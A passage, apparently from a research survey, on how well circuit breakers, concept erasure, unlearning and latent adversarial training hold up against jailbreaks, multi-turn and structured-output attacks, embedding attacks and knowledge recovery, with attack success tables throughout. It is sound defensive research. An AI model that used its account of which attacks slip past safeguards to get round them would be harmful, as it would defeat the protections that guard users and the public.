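| None (plain requests) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Automated rewriting (AutoDAN) | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Automated rewriting (TAP, transferred) | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
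| Control over the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering away from refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so if an attacker writes those words, the model tends to keep complying. Circuit breakers can interrupt the answer later, and on Llama they cut the success rate of this attack from 84.9% to 3.3%. Among text-only attacks, they were least effective against PAIR.

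The models lost little ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following scored out of 10, Llama's score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3 on Llama and stayed at 65.4 on Mistral.

Circuit breakers increased refusals on 500 harmless requests from real users, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. These requests weren't chosen to provoke refusals, so they don't test how the models handle borderline questions. XSTest normally does, but it was in the retain set, so a good score on it would be weak evidence that over-refusal is low.

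Circuit breakers also worked beyond text chat. On a model that accepts images, a white-box attack that altered the picture succeeded on 91% of 133 harmful requests without circuit breakers and 14% with them. In a test with 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools, compliance fell from 58% to 8%. When the attacker could force the model to start using a particular tool, compliance fell from 82% to 14%.

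A much simpler control came fairly close to matching circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same two datasets and stopped the model's answer as soon as the classifier flagged a token. Across five of the attack settings, the average attack success rate on Llama was 32.6% without protection, 9.0% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so it might do worse against attackers who did.

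Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted harmful requests in its own category well, but its protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its training data. The researchers also limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

### Altered embeddings and generated suffixes

The first serious challenge to circuit breakers came within months, from an attack on input embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts a prompt into before its first layer. An attacker who has the model's weights can change these numbers directly, without finding words that would produce them. Schwinn and Geisler strengthened this attack in 2024, raising its success rate from 15.7% to 100% on the protected Mistral-7B and from 9.6% to 100% on the protected Llama-3-8B.

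In the 100% figures, an attack counts as successful if any of several answers to a request was harmful. When only one answer per request was scored, the attack success rates were 57.2% and 51.7%, still far above the original figures.

Schwinn and Geisler note that the same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to this defence. They also consider such attacks unrealistic for hosted models, whose users can send only text. The result therefore shows that the original test was too weak to support a claim of white-box robustness, but we can infer little from it about what someone could do through a chat window.

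Circuit breakers did very well later that year against an automated, text-only attack. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write suffixes, strings of meaningless characters that an attacker appends to a request. With 200 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on 95 of 100 test requests against the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat. Kumar and colleagues then used the published training code to add circuit breakers to the same model, and the attack succeeded on none of the 100.

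Kumar and colleagues extended the test to 520 requests, and the attack succeeded on 10 of them, or 1.9%. They tried 200 suffixes per request, and 65 of the roughly 104,000 attempts succeeded. Few controls in the literature have held up so well against so many attempts. But the attack was not adaptive, because the generator had learned from suffixes that worked on the undefended model. Suffixes optimised against the protected model might do better. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the successful suffixes produced representations unlike any in the circuit breaker training data, but they did not measure this.

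### Conversations with several turns

People rarely attack a chatbot with meaningless characters. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to try 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat interface, with no access to the model's internals. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same one. Human reviewers and an automated judge checked the successes.

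Li and colleagues had human testers attack four defences, including Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its representations. In Zou and colleagues' tests, only the embedding attack had succeeded against Cygnet, but the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. They had less success against plain circuit breakers, although they still beat the combined results of six automated attacks by at least 19.6 percentage points. A successful attack on the plain version took 13.9 minutes on average. Li and colleagues did not compare these defences with an undefended model, so their figures don't measure how much the defences help.

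In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) compared the ordinary Llama-3-8B with a version protected by circuit breakers. They used Crescendo, a black-box method that starts with innocuous questions and builds toward the harmful request. An attacking model ran 20 conversations for each of ten requests. It succeeded in 64.2% of conversations with the ordinary model and 54.2% with the protected one.

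With at most 200 conversations per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the true reduction could be close to zero or close to 20 points. The effect also varied between requests, with the success rate falling from 56% to 7% for one and rising by about 10 points for another. The automated judge sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a success.

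To examine why the protection failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and took the final harmful answer from each. They gave the model each answer with different amounts of the preceding conversation and recorded how it represented the answer's tokens. To interpret these representations, they trained a classifier on single-turn examples from the circuit breaker and retain sets. On the protected model, the classifier was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples.

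The classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when its input included more of the conversation. In most cases, adding just one earlier turn sharply reduced the share. The same words looked much more harmful to the classifier when a direct harmful request replaced the conversation. The change seems to come from the conversation's content rather than its division into turns, because presenting all of it as a single message made almost no difference.

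This undermines the main argument for circuit breakers, because the model represented a harmful answer differently depending on what led to it. After a series of harmless-looking questions, the answer's representation was closer to those of the retain set, which training was designed to leave unchanged, so there was little to trigger the rerouting.

The analysis covers only five conversations and one attack method. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that the classifier may respond to some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harm. Even then, training the defence on single-turn examples may fail to cover multi-turn text, because the representations would still differ.

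### Why later multi-turn tests disagree

Other researchers have since repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B, with quite different results.

| Test | Attack | ASR without circuit breakers | ASR with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Crescendo | 64.2% | 54.2% |
| *NEXUS* | Crescendo | 60.0% | 47.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | Crescendo | 61.0% | 18.9% |
| Gong and colleagues | Average of five multi-turn methods | 45.6% | 17.0% |

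*NEXUS* (2025) roughly agrees with the earlier study, but *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that circuit breakers stopped more than two thirds of the Crescendo attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Without circuit breakers, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in all three tests, so a generally weaker attack is unlikely to explain the gap. Some of it may come from the choice of harmful requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues used only ten, and results varied enormously between them, while Gong and colleagues drew on HarmBench. The judges may also have scored half-garbled answers differently.

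Gong and colleagues' estimate deserves at least as much weight as the other two, because they tested five attack methods instead of one and, since they were proposing a rival defence, had no reason to favour circuit breakers. Even in their tests, 13–23% of requests succeeded under each method, compared with an average of 3.8% in the original tests.

Their own defence rewrites the model's answers to mislead the automated judges that many multi-turn attacks use to measure progress. Adding it to circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 3.0%. People reading the answers would be harder to mislead, so the combination may not stop human testers like those who broke Cygnet.

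X-Boundary, a later method related to circuit breakers, modifies the training losses to improve protection in conversations. *NEXUS* reports that the Crescendo attack had a 37.0% success rate against it, 10.5 points lower than against ordinary circuit breakers. On the somewhat newer Llama-3.1-8B, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that 18.1% of multi-turn jailbreaks succeeded against X-Boundary on the first attempt. Such training seems to help, but a substantial share of attacks still succeed. These models are also much smaller than the ones companies now deploy, so the results may not carry over.

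### Adaptive attacks and structured output

In a study of 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues attacked a circuit breaker and reached an attack success rate of 100% on HarmBench. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks, with feedback on how well each one worked. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out mistakes by the judge.

This result is more damaging than the one on input embeddings because the attack used ordinary text, so secrecy and limited access would offer less protection. It still required a determined attacker, and Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how much effort it takes to break the defense. Their 100% attack success rate is compatible with the 1.9% for generated suffixes because the suffix generator had learned to break a different model.

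Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to training on a fixed set of attacks. That explanation doesn't quite fit, since the circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers rather than jailbreaks. But a fixed set of harmful representations could cause the same problem if an attacker can find a prompt that leads to the same answer through different representations.

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of access. Many services let developers specify a format for the model's answer, then block any token that would violate it. This gives an attacker some influence over the answer as well as the prompt. The test used 50 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B, with and without circuit breakers.

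| Attack | ASR without circuit breakers | ASR with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 82% | 6% |
| Format only | 84% | 32% |
| Format with an indirectly stated request | 24% | 14% |
| Prompt and format combined | 94% | 78% |

Circuit breakers blocked most attacks that used only the prompt or only the format. The third row is less informative because the small model often failed to work out the indirect request even without protection. Attacks that combined the prompt and format succeeded far more often than those using either alone, and circuit breakers reduced their success rate by only 16 points.

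Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt keeps the harmful representation from forming and that the format then makes the model answer. They did not examine the activations, but their explanation matches what Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in conversations. In both cases, the defence fails when the context leads the model to process a harmful answer as an ordinary one.

Protection did little harm to legitimate users of the feature. On 200 harmless formatting tasks, split into four groups by difficulty, the share of valid answers was unchanged in two groups, fell by 2 percentage points in one and rose by 6 in the hardest.

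### Which threats circuit breakers reduce

Circuit breakers work best against single messages from people who copy a published jailbreak or run a general-purpose tool. Independent tests support the original results for these attacks. The success rate of the generated suffixes fell from 95 in 100 requests to 0, and that of the prompt-only attack in the structured-output test fell from 82% to 6%. Since circuit breakers reduce the model's ability only slightly, a developer could reasonably add them for this benefit alone, after checking for over-refusal on borderline questions.

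Circuit breakers are less dependable against attacks that unfold over a conversation. In the three Crescendo comparisons, they reduced successful attacks by 16%, 21% and 69% in relative terms, and even with the largest reduction, attacks still succeeded on nearly one request in five. Skilled testers typically needed only about 15 minutes to succeed. Circuit breakers keep no record of failed attempts from one conversation to the next, so a service that relies on them also needs a way to detect users who keep trying.

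There is no good evidence that circuit breakers give meaningful protection against a well-resourced attacker who adapts to the defence, or against anyone who holds the weights. For the models in these tests, someone with the weights wouldn't need the embedding attack, because the original versions without circuit breakers are public.

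## Do erased concepts stay erased?

Concept erasure is more ambitious than circuit breakers, which try to make harmful answers break down. It aims to leave a model unable to produce the concept at all. Much of the research uses text-to-image models, where the target can be as simple as a dog or a painter's style, and a detector can check whether it appears in the picture.

### How a prompt shapes an image

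A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, often 50, until an image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt's tokens into embeddings, which enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers, as *TRACE* (2025) explains. For each embedding e, such a layer computes a key and a value,

k = W_K e, v = W_V e.

Each region of the unfinished image gives more weight to tokens whose keys match it, then adds their values to its own activation. The matrices W_K and W_V therefore determine how each word affects the image.

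At each step, the model predicts the noise with the prompt (ε_c) and without it (ε_∅), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_∅ + s(ε_c − ε_∅).

This is called guidance, and s is usually well above 1.

### Three ways to erase a concept

ESD, one of the standard erasure methods, uses fine-tuning. When the prompt names the unwanted concept, the edited model learns to predict

ε_∅ − η(ε_c − ε_∅),

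where η sets the strength. Putting this in place of ε_c in the guidance rule gives ε_∅ − sη(ε_c − ε_∅), so the prompt now pushes the image away from the concept.

UCE changes the cross-attention matrices directly, with no training. It looks for a new matrix W that gives the unwanted word the output of a substitute and leaves other words alone, by minimising

Σ ‖W e_i − W_old e_i*‖² + Σ ‖W e_j − W_old e_j‖².

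The first sum covers the words to erase, each with a substitute e_i*, and the second covers the words to preserve. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit is very fast.

A small example shows how such an edit can leave the original concept reachable. Suppose embeddings have three numbers (a, b, c) and the old matrix turns them into (a + c, b). The word "dog" is (1, 0, 0) and produces (1, 0), while "cat" is (0, 1, 0) and produces (0, 1). An edit that sends "dog" to the cat output and changes nothing else turns (a, b, c) into (c, a + b). Now "dog" produces (0, 1), a cat, but the embedding (0, 0, 1), which belongs to no word, still produces (1, 0), the original dog.

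Other methods intervene while the model runs. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks for the unwanted concept in the unfinished image and corrects the image during the remaining steps, without changing the model's weights. SAeUron uses an SAE to suppress the features associated with a concept. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes work in which SAE features detected concepts in image generators well, but steering directly with those features caused visual artifacts.

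### M-ErasureBench

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared ESD, UCE and Receler, a fine-tuning method that includes adversarial prompts in its training. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model, and tested each category with 150 combinations of a prompt and a random starting point. They measured the concept reproduction rate, the share of images in which an automated detector finds the target concept. Without erasure, the rate was 96%.

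The testers also tried two kinds of input other than text. To make a learned embedding, a program adjusts the numbers that represent a made-up word until the model draws a given reference picture. Image inversion runs the denoising process backwards to find the noise that would lead to a given picture, then generates an image from that noise. The white-box versions used the erased model for these calculations, while the black-box versions used the original public model and then applied the result to the erased one.

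| Input | Access | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Prompts only | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | Prompts only | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embeddings | White-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embeddings | Black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embeddings from altered pictures | Black-box | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Inverted image, no prompt | White-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
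| Inverted image, no prompt | Black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted image, prompt names the concept | Black-box | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

Receler was the only method that adversarial prompts did not weaken on average, but they raised the reproduction rate for automobiles from 51% to 79%. A low success rate also offers less protection when a user can ask for several images. Adversarial prompts for airplanes worked 8.7% of the time against Receler, so ten independent tries would produce at least one airplane about 60% of the time.

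Weng and colleagues used adversarial prompts from one existing attack with its standard settings and did not tune it to each eraser. The white-box attack is closer to an adaptive attack because it learns embeddings by optimising them against the erased model itself, and it raised Receler's rate to 56%. This is a realistic threat for open models, but a hosted service that accepts only text would block it.

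The results for inverted images look the worst but are harder to interpret. Inversion and generation nearly undo each other, so the starting noise already carries most of the reference picture. A model that had never seen a dog might also reproduce a picture of one this way, but Weng and colleagues did not test such a model. The requester already has the picture, so the main risk is that the model will edit or vary it.

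*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) partly answers this objection. It tests whether the noise that leads to an image of an erased concept is also likely, meaning that it resembles the random noise from which the model normally starts. For many erasure methods, it found likely noise that produced good pictures of erased concepts. This is better evidence that the concepts remained, since a model could in principle start from such noise without any reference picture.

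Weng and colleagues also propose a repair called IRECE. At one step of image generation, it finds the regions of the unfinished image that respond most to the erased concept and replaces them with fresh noise. In the white-box test with inverted images and no prompt, IRECE cut reproduction of the erased concept from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 95% to 54% for UCE and from 94% to 42% for Receler. But someone with white-box access could leave IRECE out, so the repair makes more sense for a service that runs the model itself.

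### Removed or merely avoided?

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure might work. In avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt's guidance, but the model keeps its knowledge of the concept. In removal, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept whatever the input.

An ordinary prompt cannot distinguish a model that has lost a concept from one that still has it but no longer draws it when asked, because both draw something else. If a method that the erasure did not cover brings the concept back, without itself supplying the concept, the model still had it. If every method tried fails, removal becomes more plausible, though an untested method might still work.

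Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, trying several ways to recover the erased concepts. They used learned embeddings and adversarial prompts, and they added extra noise during generation so that it could deviate further from its usual path. They also had the original model complete the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model complete the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

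| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Extra noise | Finishing the original's picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 27% | 22% | 62% | 75% |
| ESD-x (cross-attention only) | 4% | 66% | 21% | 31% | 55% | 71% |
| ESD-u (denoising network) | 1% | 32% | 17% | 28% | 37% | 70% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 7% | 13% | 45% | 72% |
| Task vector | 2% | 6% | 10% | 11% | 6% | 60% |
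| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 4% | 1% | 21% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

UCE and both versions of ESD mostly make the model avoid the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, comes closest to removing it. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

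RECE and STEREO show why an erasure method needs more than one test. RECE repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's to remove what earlier edits missed. Adversarial prompts rarely recovered the erased concept, but learned embeddings usually did. STEREO combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning, and it resisted both attacks. However, when given the original model's unfinished picture of the erased concept, it still completed it about a fifth of the time.

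The half-finished pictures also contain some information about the concept, but that information was the same for every method. UCE turned the pictures into the erased concept 62% of the time and gradient ascent only 3%, so the information cannot explain the difference. A related test, in which the model filled in a hidden part of a picture, separated the methods less well. The classifier processed the whole picture, including the visible part, and the success rate was 62–69% for every method.

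The methods that came closest to removing the concept also did the most damage to unrelated ones. With gradient ascent and STEREO, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only about half of the images, compared with 70–75% for UCE, ESD and RECE. This damage may explain part of the two methods' resistance, since a generally worse model will also draw the erased concept worse. It is very unlikely to explain all of it, because the gradient-ascent model produced the erased concept from learned embeddings only 1% of the time.

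The images a model generates in place of an erased concept give a further clue to whether the concept was removed or is only being avoided. As gradient ascent or a task vector grew stronger, the images moved steadily toward one nearby alternative. ESD's replacements were more varied, as if the model had received no useful prompt. Lu and colleagues say that this clue can mislead, because avoidance may also produce consistent replacements.

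### An audit with SAE features

Shi and colleagues looked for erased concepts by intervening inside the model. They compared the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. Using an SAE trained on the original model, they found features that responded to the concept more weakly after erasure. They then tried to bring the concept back with ordinary steering, adding a fixed vector built from about 30 of these features to the erased model's activations. They kept the prompts, random starting points and weights the same, and used new scenes for the final test. As a control, they built a second vector by assigning the same values to random features.

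The main test combined six erasure methods with 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough usable images. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if its vector outperformed the random one by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. Concepts were recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations. These included 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, and 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

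The figure of 40 is probably too high because Shi and colleagues counted a success under either of two rules for choosing layers, which recovered 22 and 37 combinations separately. They also call this part of the study exploratory because earlier test results had influenced some of their choices. For cats erased with UCE, the vector worked on 76% of the exploratory test images. In a new test with all choices fixed in advance, it worked on 7 of 48 images, compared with 0 of 48 for random features. That difference of about 15 points is real but below their own 20-point standard.

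The detector sometimes counted fragments as matches, such as cat fur without a cat. Human raters were stricter about content. In a separate sample, they found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 steered images and 1 of 20 random controls.

A deeper problem is that the vector comes from the original model and may supply what the erased model lacks, since it can produce the concept even when the prompt describes something else. Shi and colleagues accept this and do not claim to measure how much knowledge survived. Their audit shows that the rest of the network can still turn an internal signal for "cat" into an image of a cat. That matters if someone can edit activations, but it is weak evidence of what a prompt could achieve.

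### A cleaner test in language models

In language models, researchers usually call erasure "unlearning", and the target is often a body of hazardous knowledge. With text, researchers can also test for leftover knowledge without supplying it to the model. Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the facts that a method was supposed to remove, then check whether it recovers other facts that nobody could guess from the first set.

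Suppose a developer tries to remove 100 strangers' birthdays from a model. A tester then retrains the model on 80 of them and asks for the other 20. The 80 birthdays contain no clue to the other 20, so if the model gets most of those right, the information must still have been in its weights after the attempted removal.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports that none of the unlearning methods in this early work came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) found a similar weakness in RMU, a leading method. Fine-tuning on just 10 unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous abilities that RMU was meant to remove, and so did removing certain directions from the activations.

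### Hidden knowledge in 23 models

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, who also did the work on single neurons, published a broader study at Anthropic of 23 public models from which developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the test used the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in the WMDP-cyber benchmark. On the standard version, the models' accuracy had fallen toward chance while their general ability held up.

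Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. This measure alone does not prove that the knowledge survived, since a correct answer may also rank first because its wording sounds more natural.

The evidence from inside the models is stronger. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20–100 times more active on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but stayed quiet on other text. These neurons added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought lost answers back, whereas restoring random neurons did almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports that the group contained a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons,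 or roughly one in 10,000. Because so few neurons could hardly store all the recovered answers, the knowledge was almost certainly elsewhere in the network.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from 2024, had already reported a similar result for RMU. On hazardous topics, RMU filled the residual stream with meaningless activity, and removing that activity mostly restored coherent answers. Circuit breakers work similarly, so it is not surprising that both methods leave the underlying ability in place.

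Other methods, including gradient ascent and one called TAR, seemed to let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. They also did more damage to unrelated text. But gradient ascent came closest to removal in Lu and colleagues' image tests, so a method's results on images may not carry over to language.

The study did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack. It also counted models rather than methods. The nine models that passed may still contain the knowledge the edits were meant to remove. An edit can stop a model from ranking the right answer first by removing the knowledge or by disrupting the model more thoroughly.

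### Resisting prompts without forgetting

Knowledge that survives unlearning is a smaller problem if no prompt can reach it. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. RMU and TAR held up against their prompt attacks, but one simple change to the prompt brought accuracy under ELM back to 57.3%.

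Jang and colleagues describe RMU and TAR as robust unlearning. The later findings suggest that this description is too broad, because RMU's effect on hazardous topics is largely removable noise and TAR's models still seem to compute the answers they suppress. Both methods may therefore be useful for a hosted model, whose users can only send prompts, but give much less protection once someone has the weights. Even for hosted models, the protection depends on how hard attackers try. Łucki and colleagues found that jailbreaks that had reportedly failed against unlearning could succeed when used more carefully.

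The two studies also differ on whether a model's probabilities show knowledge that its answers do not. Jang and colleagues found that accuracy measured from probabilities closely tracked accuracy measured from answers, and concluded that unlearned models were unlikely to retain knowledge masked by a change in answer format. Shone and Dunlap found a large gap between the two measures. They scored the full text of each answer, which may detect knowledge that other ways of reading the probabilities miss.

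Unlearning seems to be more than a new form of refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* removed the refusal direction from several unlearned models to see whether the erased knowledge would return. Only one model, a variant of RMU, allowed a proper test, and its knowledge did not return. The others had too little refusal to remove, kept refusing anyway, or produced text too garbled to judge.

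### Methods that might remove more

*Erase or Hide?* (2026) also finds that common unlearning methods create neurons that hide knowledge, and proposes a training method called Ssiuu to prevent this. Ssiuu penalises changes that suppress an answer by adding a new negative influence on it, so training mainly has to weaken the original knowledge instead. It beat strong alternatives in two tests that retrained the model after unlearning. Retraining is the right kind of test because it is how hidden knowledge usually comes back, but these results come from the method's own developers.

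Shone and Dunlap doubt that a finished model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge beyond the data that a developer lists for removal. The same neurons help represent many facts, so removing some facts damages others. They suggest keeping hazardous knowledge separate from the start of training. Anthropic has tried this with a method called GRAM, which confines knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses to a part of the model that a developer can switch off. So far, Anthropic has measured only how well the model predicts text and has not tested GRAM on a frontier-scale model. Some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

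## Does training against attacks make these controls more robust?

Of three methods for erasing concepts from image generators, Receler held up best under adversarial prompts, and its training had included such prompts. Developers have also tried adversarial training on language models, attacking the model during training and teaching it to behave well anyway. Searching for attack prompts takes a lot of computation because text can change only by whole tokens. Attacking the model's activations takes less, because they can change by any amount and a program can calculate which small change would do the most harm. Training against these changes should also stop unforeseen jailbreaks if they disturb activations in similar ways.

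### The worst allowed disturbance

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Latent adversarial training (LAT) solves a minimum–maximum problem:

min_θ Σ max_δ L(g(h + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here h is an activation at a chosen layer, δ is a disturbance added to it, and g is the rest of the model, which turns h + δ into an answer. The loss L measures how far that answer is from the desired one, y, such as a refusal. The inner step finds the disturbance of length ε or less that moves the answer furthest from y. The outer step adjusts the model's weights, θ, to keep the answer close to y even with that disturbance.

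Suppose a model refuses when an activation's projection onto the refusal direction is above 2, and a harmful request has a projection of 3. With ε = 1.5, the worst disturbance points opposite the refusal direction and lowers the projection to 1.5, so the model complies. To make the model refuse despite this disturbance, training has to raise the request's projection above 3.5. If it reaches 3.6, a jailbreak that lowers the projection by 1 no longer works, but one that lowers it by 2 still does. Training may also raise the projections of harmless requests that resemble the harmful one, which would cause over-refusal.

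The allowed set does not match the shifts that prompts can cause. It leaves out larger shifts and shifts at layers or tokens where training adds no disturbance. It also includes activations that no prompt could produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training can then cover failures that nobody has an example of. On images, their method did better than ordinary adversarial training against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. But in some runs on a language model, it strengthened a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that the researchers had planted and wanted to remove.

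### Latent adversarial training and its later tests

Casper and colleagues used disturbances that pushed the model away from good answers in general. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses disturbances that push the model toward a specific harmful answer. The inner step searches for the disturbance that makes this answer most likely and adds it to the prompt's tokens at four layers. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on Llama-3-8B. The last column shows results for LAT combined with refusal training and a related method that disturbs the input embeddings.

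| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Control over the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised suffixes (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

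Refusal training accounted for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which it made more effective. LAT prevented much of the remaining attack success. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. But Sheshadri and colleagues manually found prompts that jailbroke it.

Later tests were less favourable. Human testers hired by Li and colleagues broke a LAT version of Llama-3-8B on 75.4% of 240 requests, while six automated attacks together broke it on only 10.0%. Circuit breakers did better against both the human testers (51.7%) and the automated attacks (8.3%). One tester reported that the LAT model sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one.

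LAT can also be weak against automated attacks when they are unusual. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested LAT on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LAT cut average StrongREJECT scores (out of 100) by more than half against most of the seven attacks, but only from 22–26 to 19–23 against one that hides the request in computer code.

Chen and colleagues blame the inner step, which keeps producing the same kind of failure because it always aims at a fixed answer. Their own method looks for 64 disturbances at once and has no target answer. It records the average shift that each disturbance causes at a later layer, places these shifts side by side as the columns of a matrix C, and maximises

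‖C‖_* = the sum of C's singular values.

This sum, called the nuclear norm, is larger when the shifts are both large and different from one another. For two shifts of length 1, it is about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The method cut the scores for the code-based attack to 6–9, although training included no examples of that attack. In a separate experiment, the 64 most dissimilar disturbances out of 512 protected the model as well as all 512 did, so variety seems to matter more than quantity.

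Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They report that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings and translations because training covers too little of the range of real prompts. To fix this, they generate more varied prompts with a second language model. In Chen and colleagues' test, this method did little better than LAT against the code-based attack, with scores of 19–21. More varied prompts may not be enough if the inner step still aims at a fixed answer.

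LAT also offers little protection against someone who can edit the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) took three versions of Llama 2 7B, removed each one's own refusal direction, and gave them 520 harmful requests. The standard version still refused 20% of them, a version trained with disturbed input embeddings refused 38%, and the LAT version refused 17%. The gap between 17% and 20% is within the margin of error, so LAT probably made no difference to this attack. It did make refusal more concentrated, with two directions explaining 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the standard version.

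### Simulating jailbreaks to train a steering control

In May 2026, *Steering Beyond the Support* applied adversarial training to a steering control and left the model's weights alone. The control is a small neural network that assigns a score f(h) to every activation, and the method moves the activation uphill in 20 small steps:

h ← h + η∇f(h).

Here ∇f(h) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and η scales each step. Because this direction depends on the activation h, the control can push different jailbreaks in different directions. The distance moved depends on the slope. With η = 0.1, 20 steps move an activation a distance of 2 if the slope stays at 1, but only 0.04 if it stays at 0.02.

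Training has an inner and an outer step. The inner step simulates jailbroken activations by adding disturbances to the activations of plain harmful requests, which the model refuses. It favours disturbances that strongly change later layers and that land where the score is nearly flat, so that the current control can't correct them. The outer step then reshapes the score to make it highest for refusal activations, nearly flat around harmless prompts, and steep around the simulated jailbreaks.

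The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over six families of attack, followed by the share of borderline OR-Bench questions that the model refused.

| Control | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 7% | 59.7 / 2% | 33.3 / 5% |
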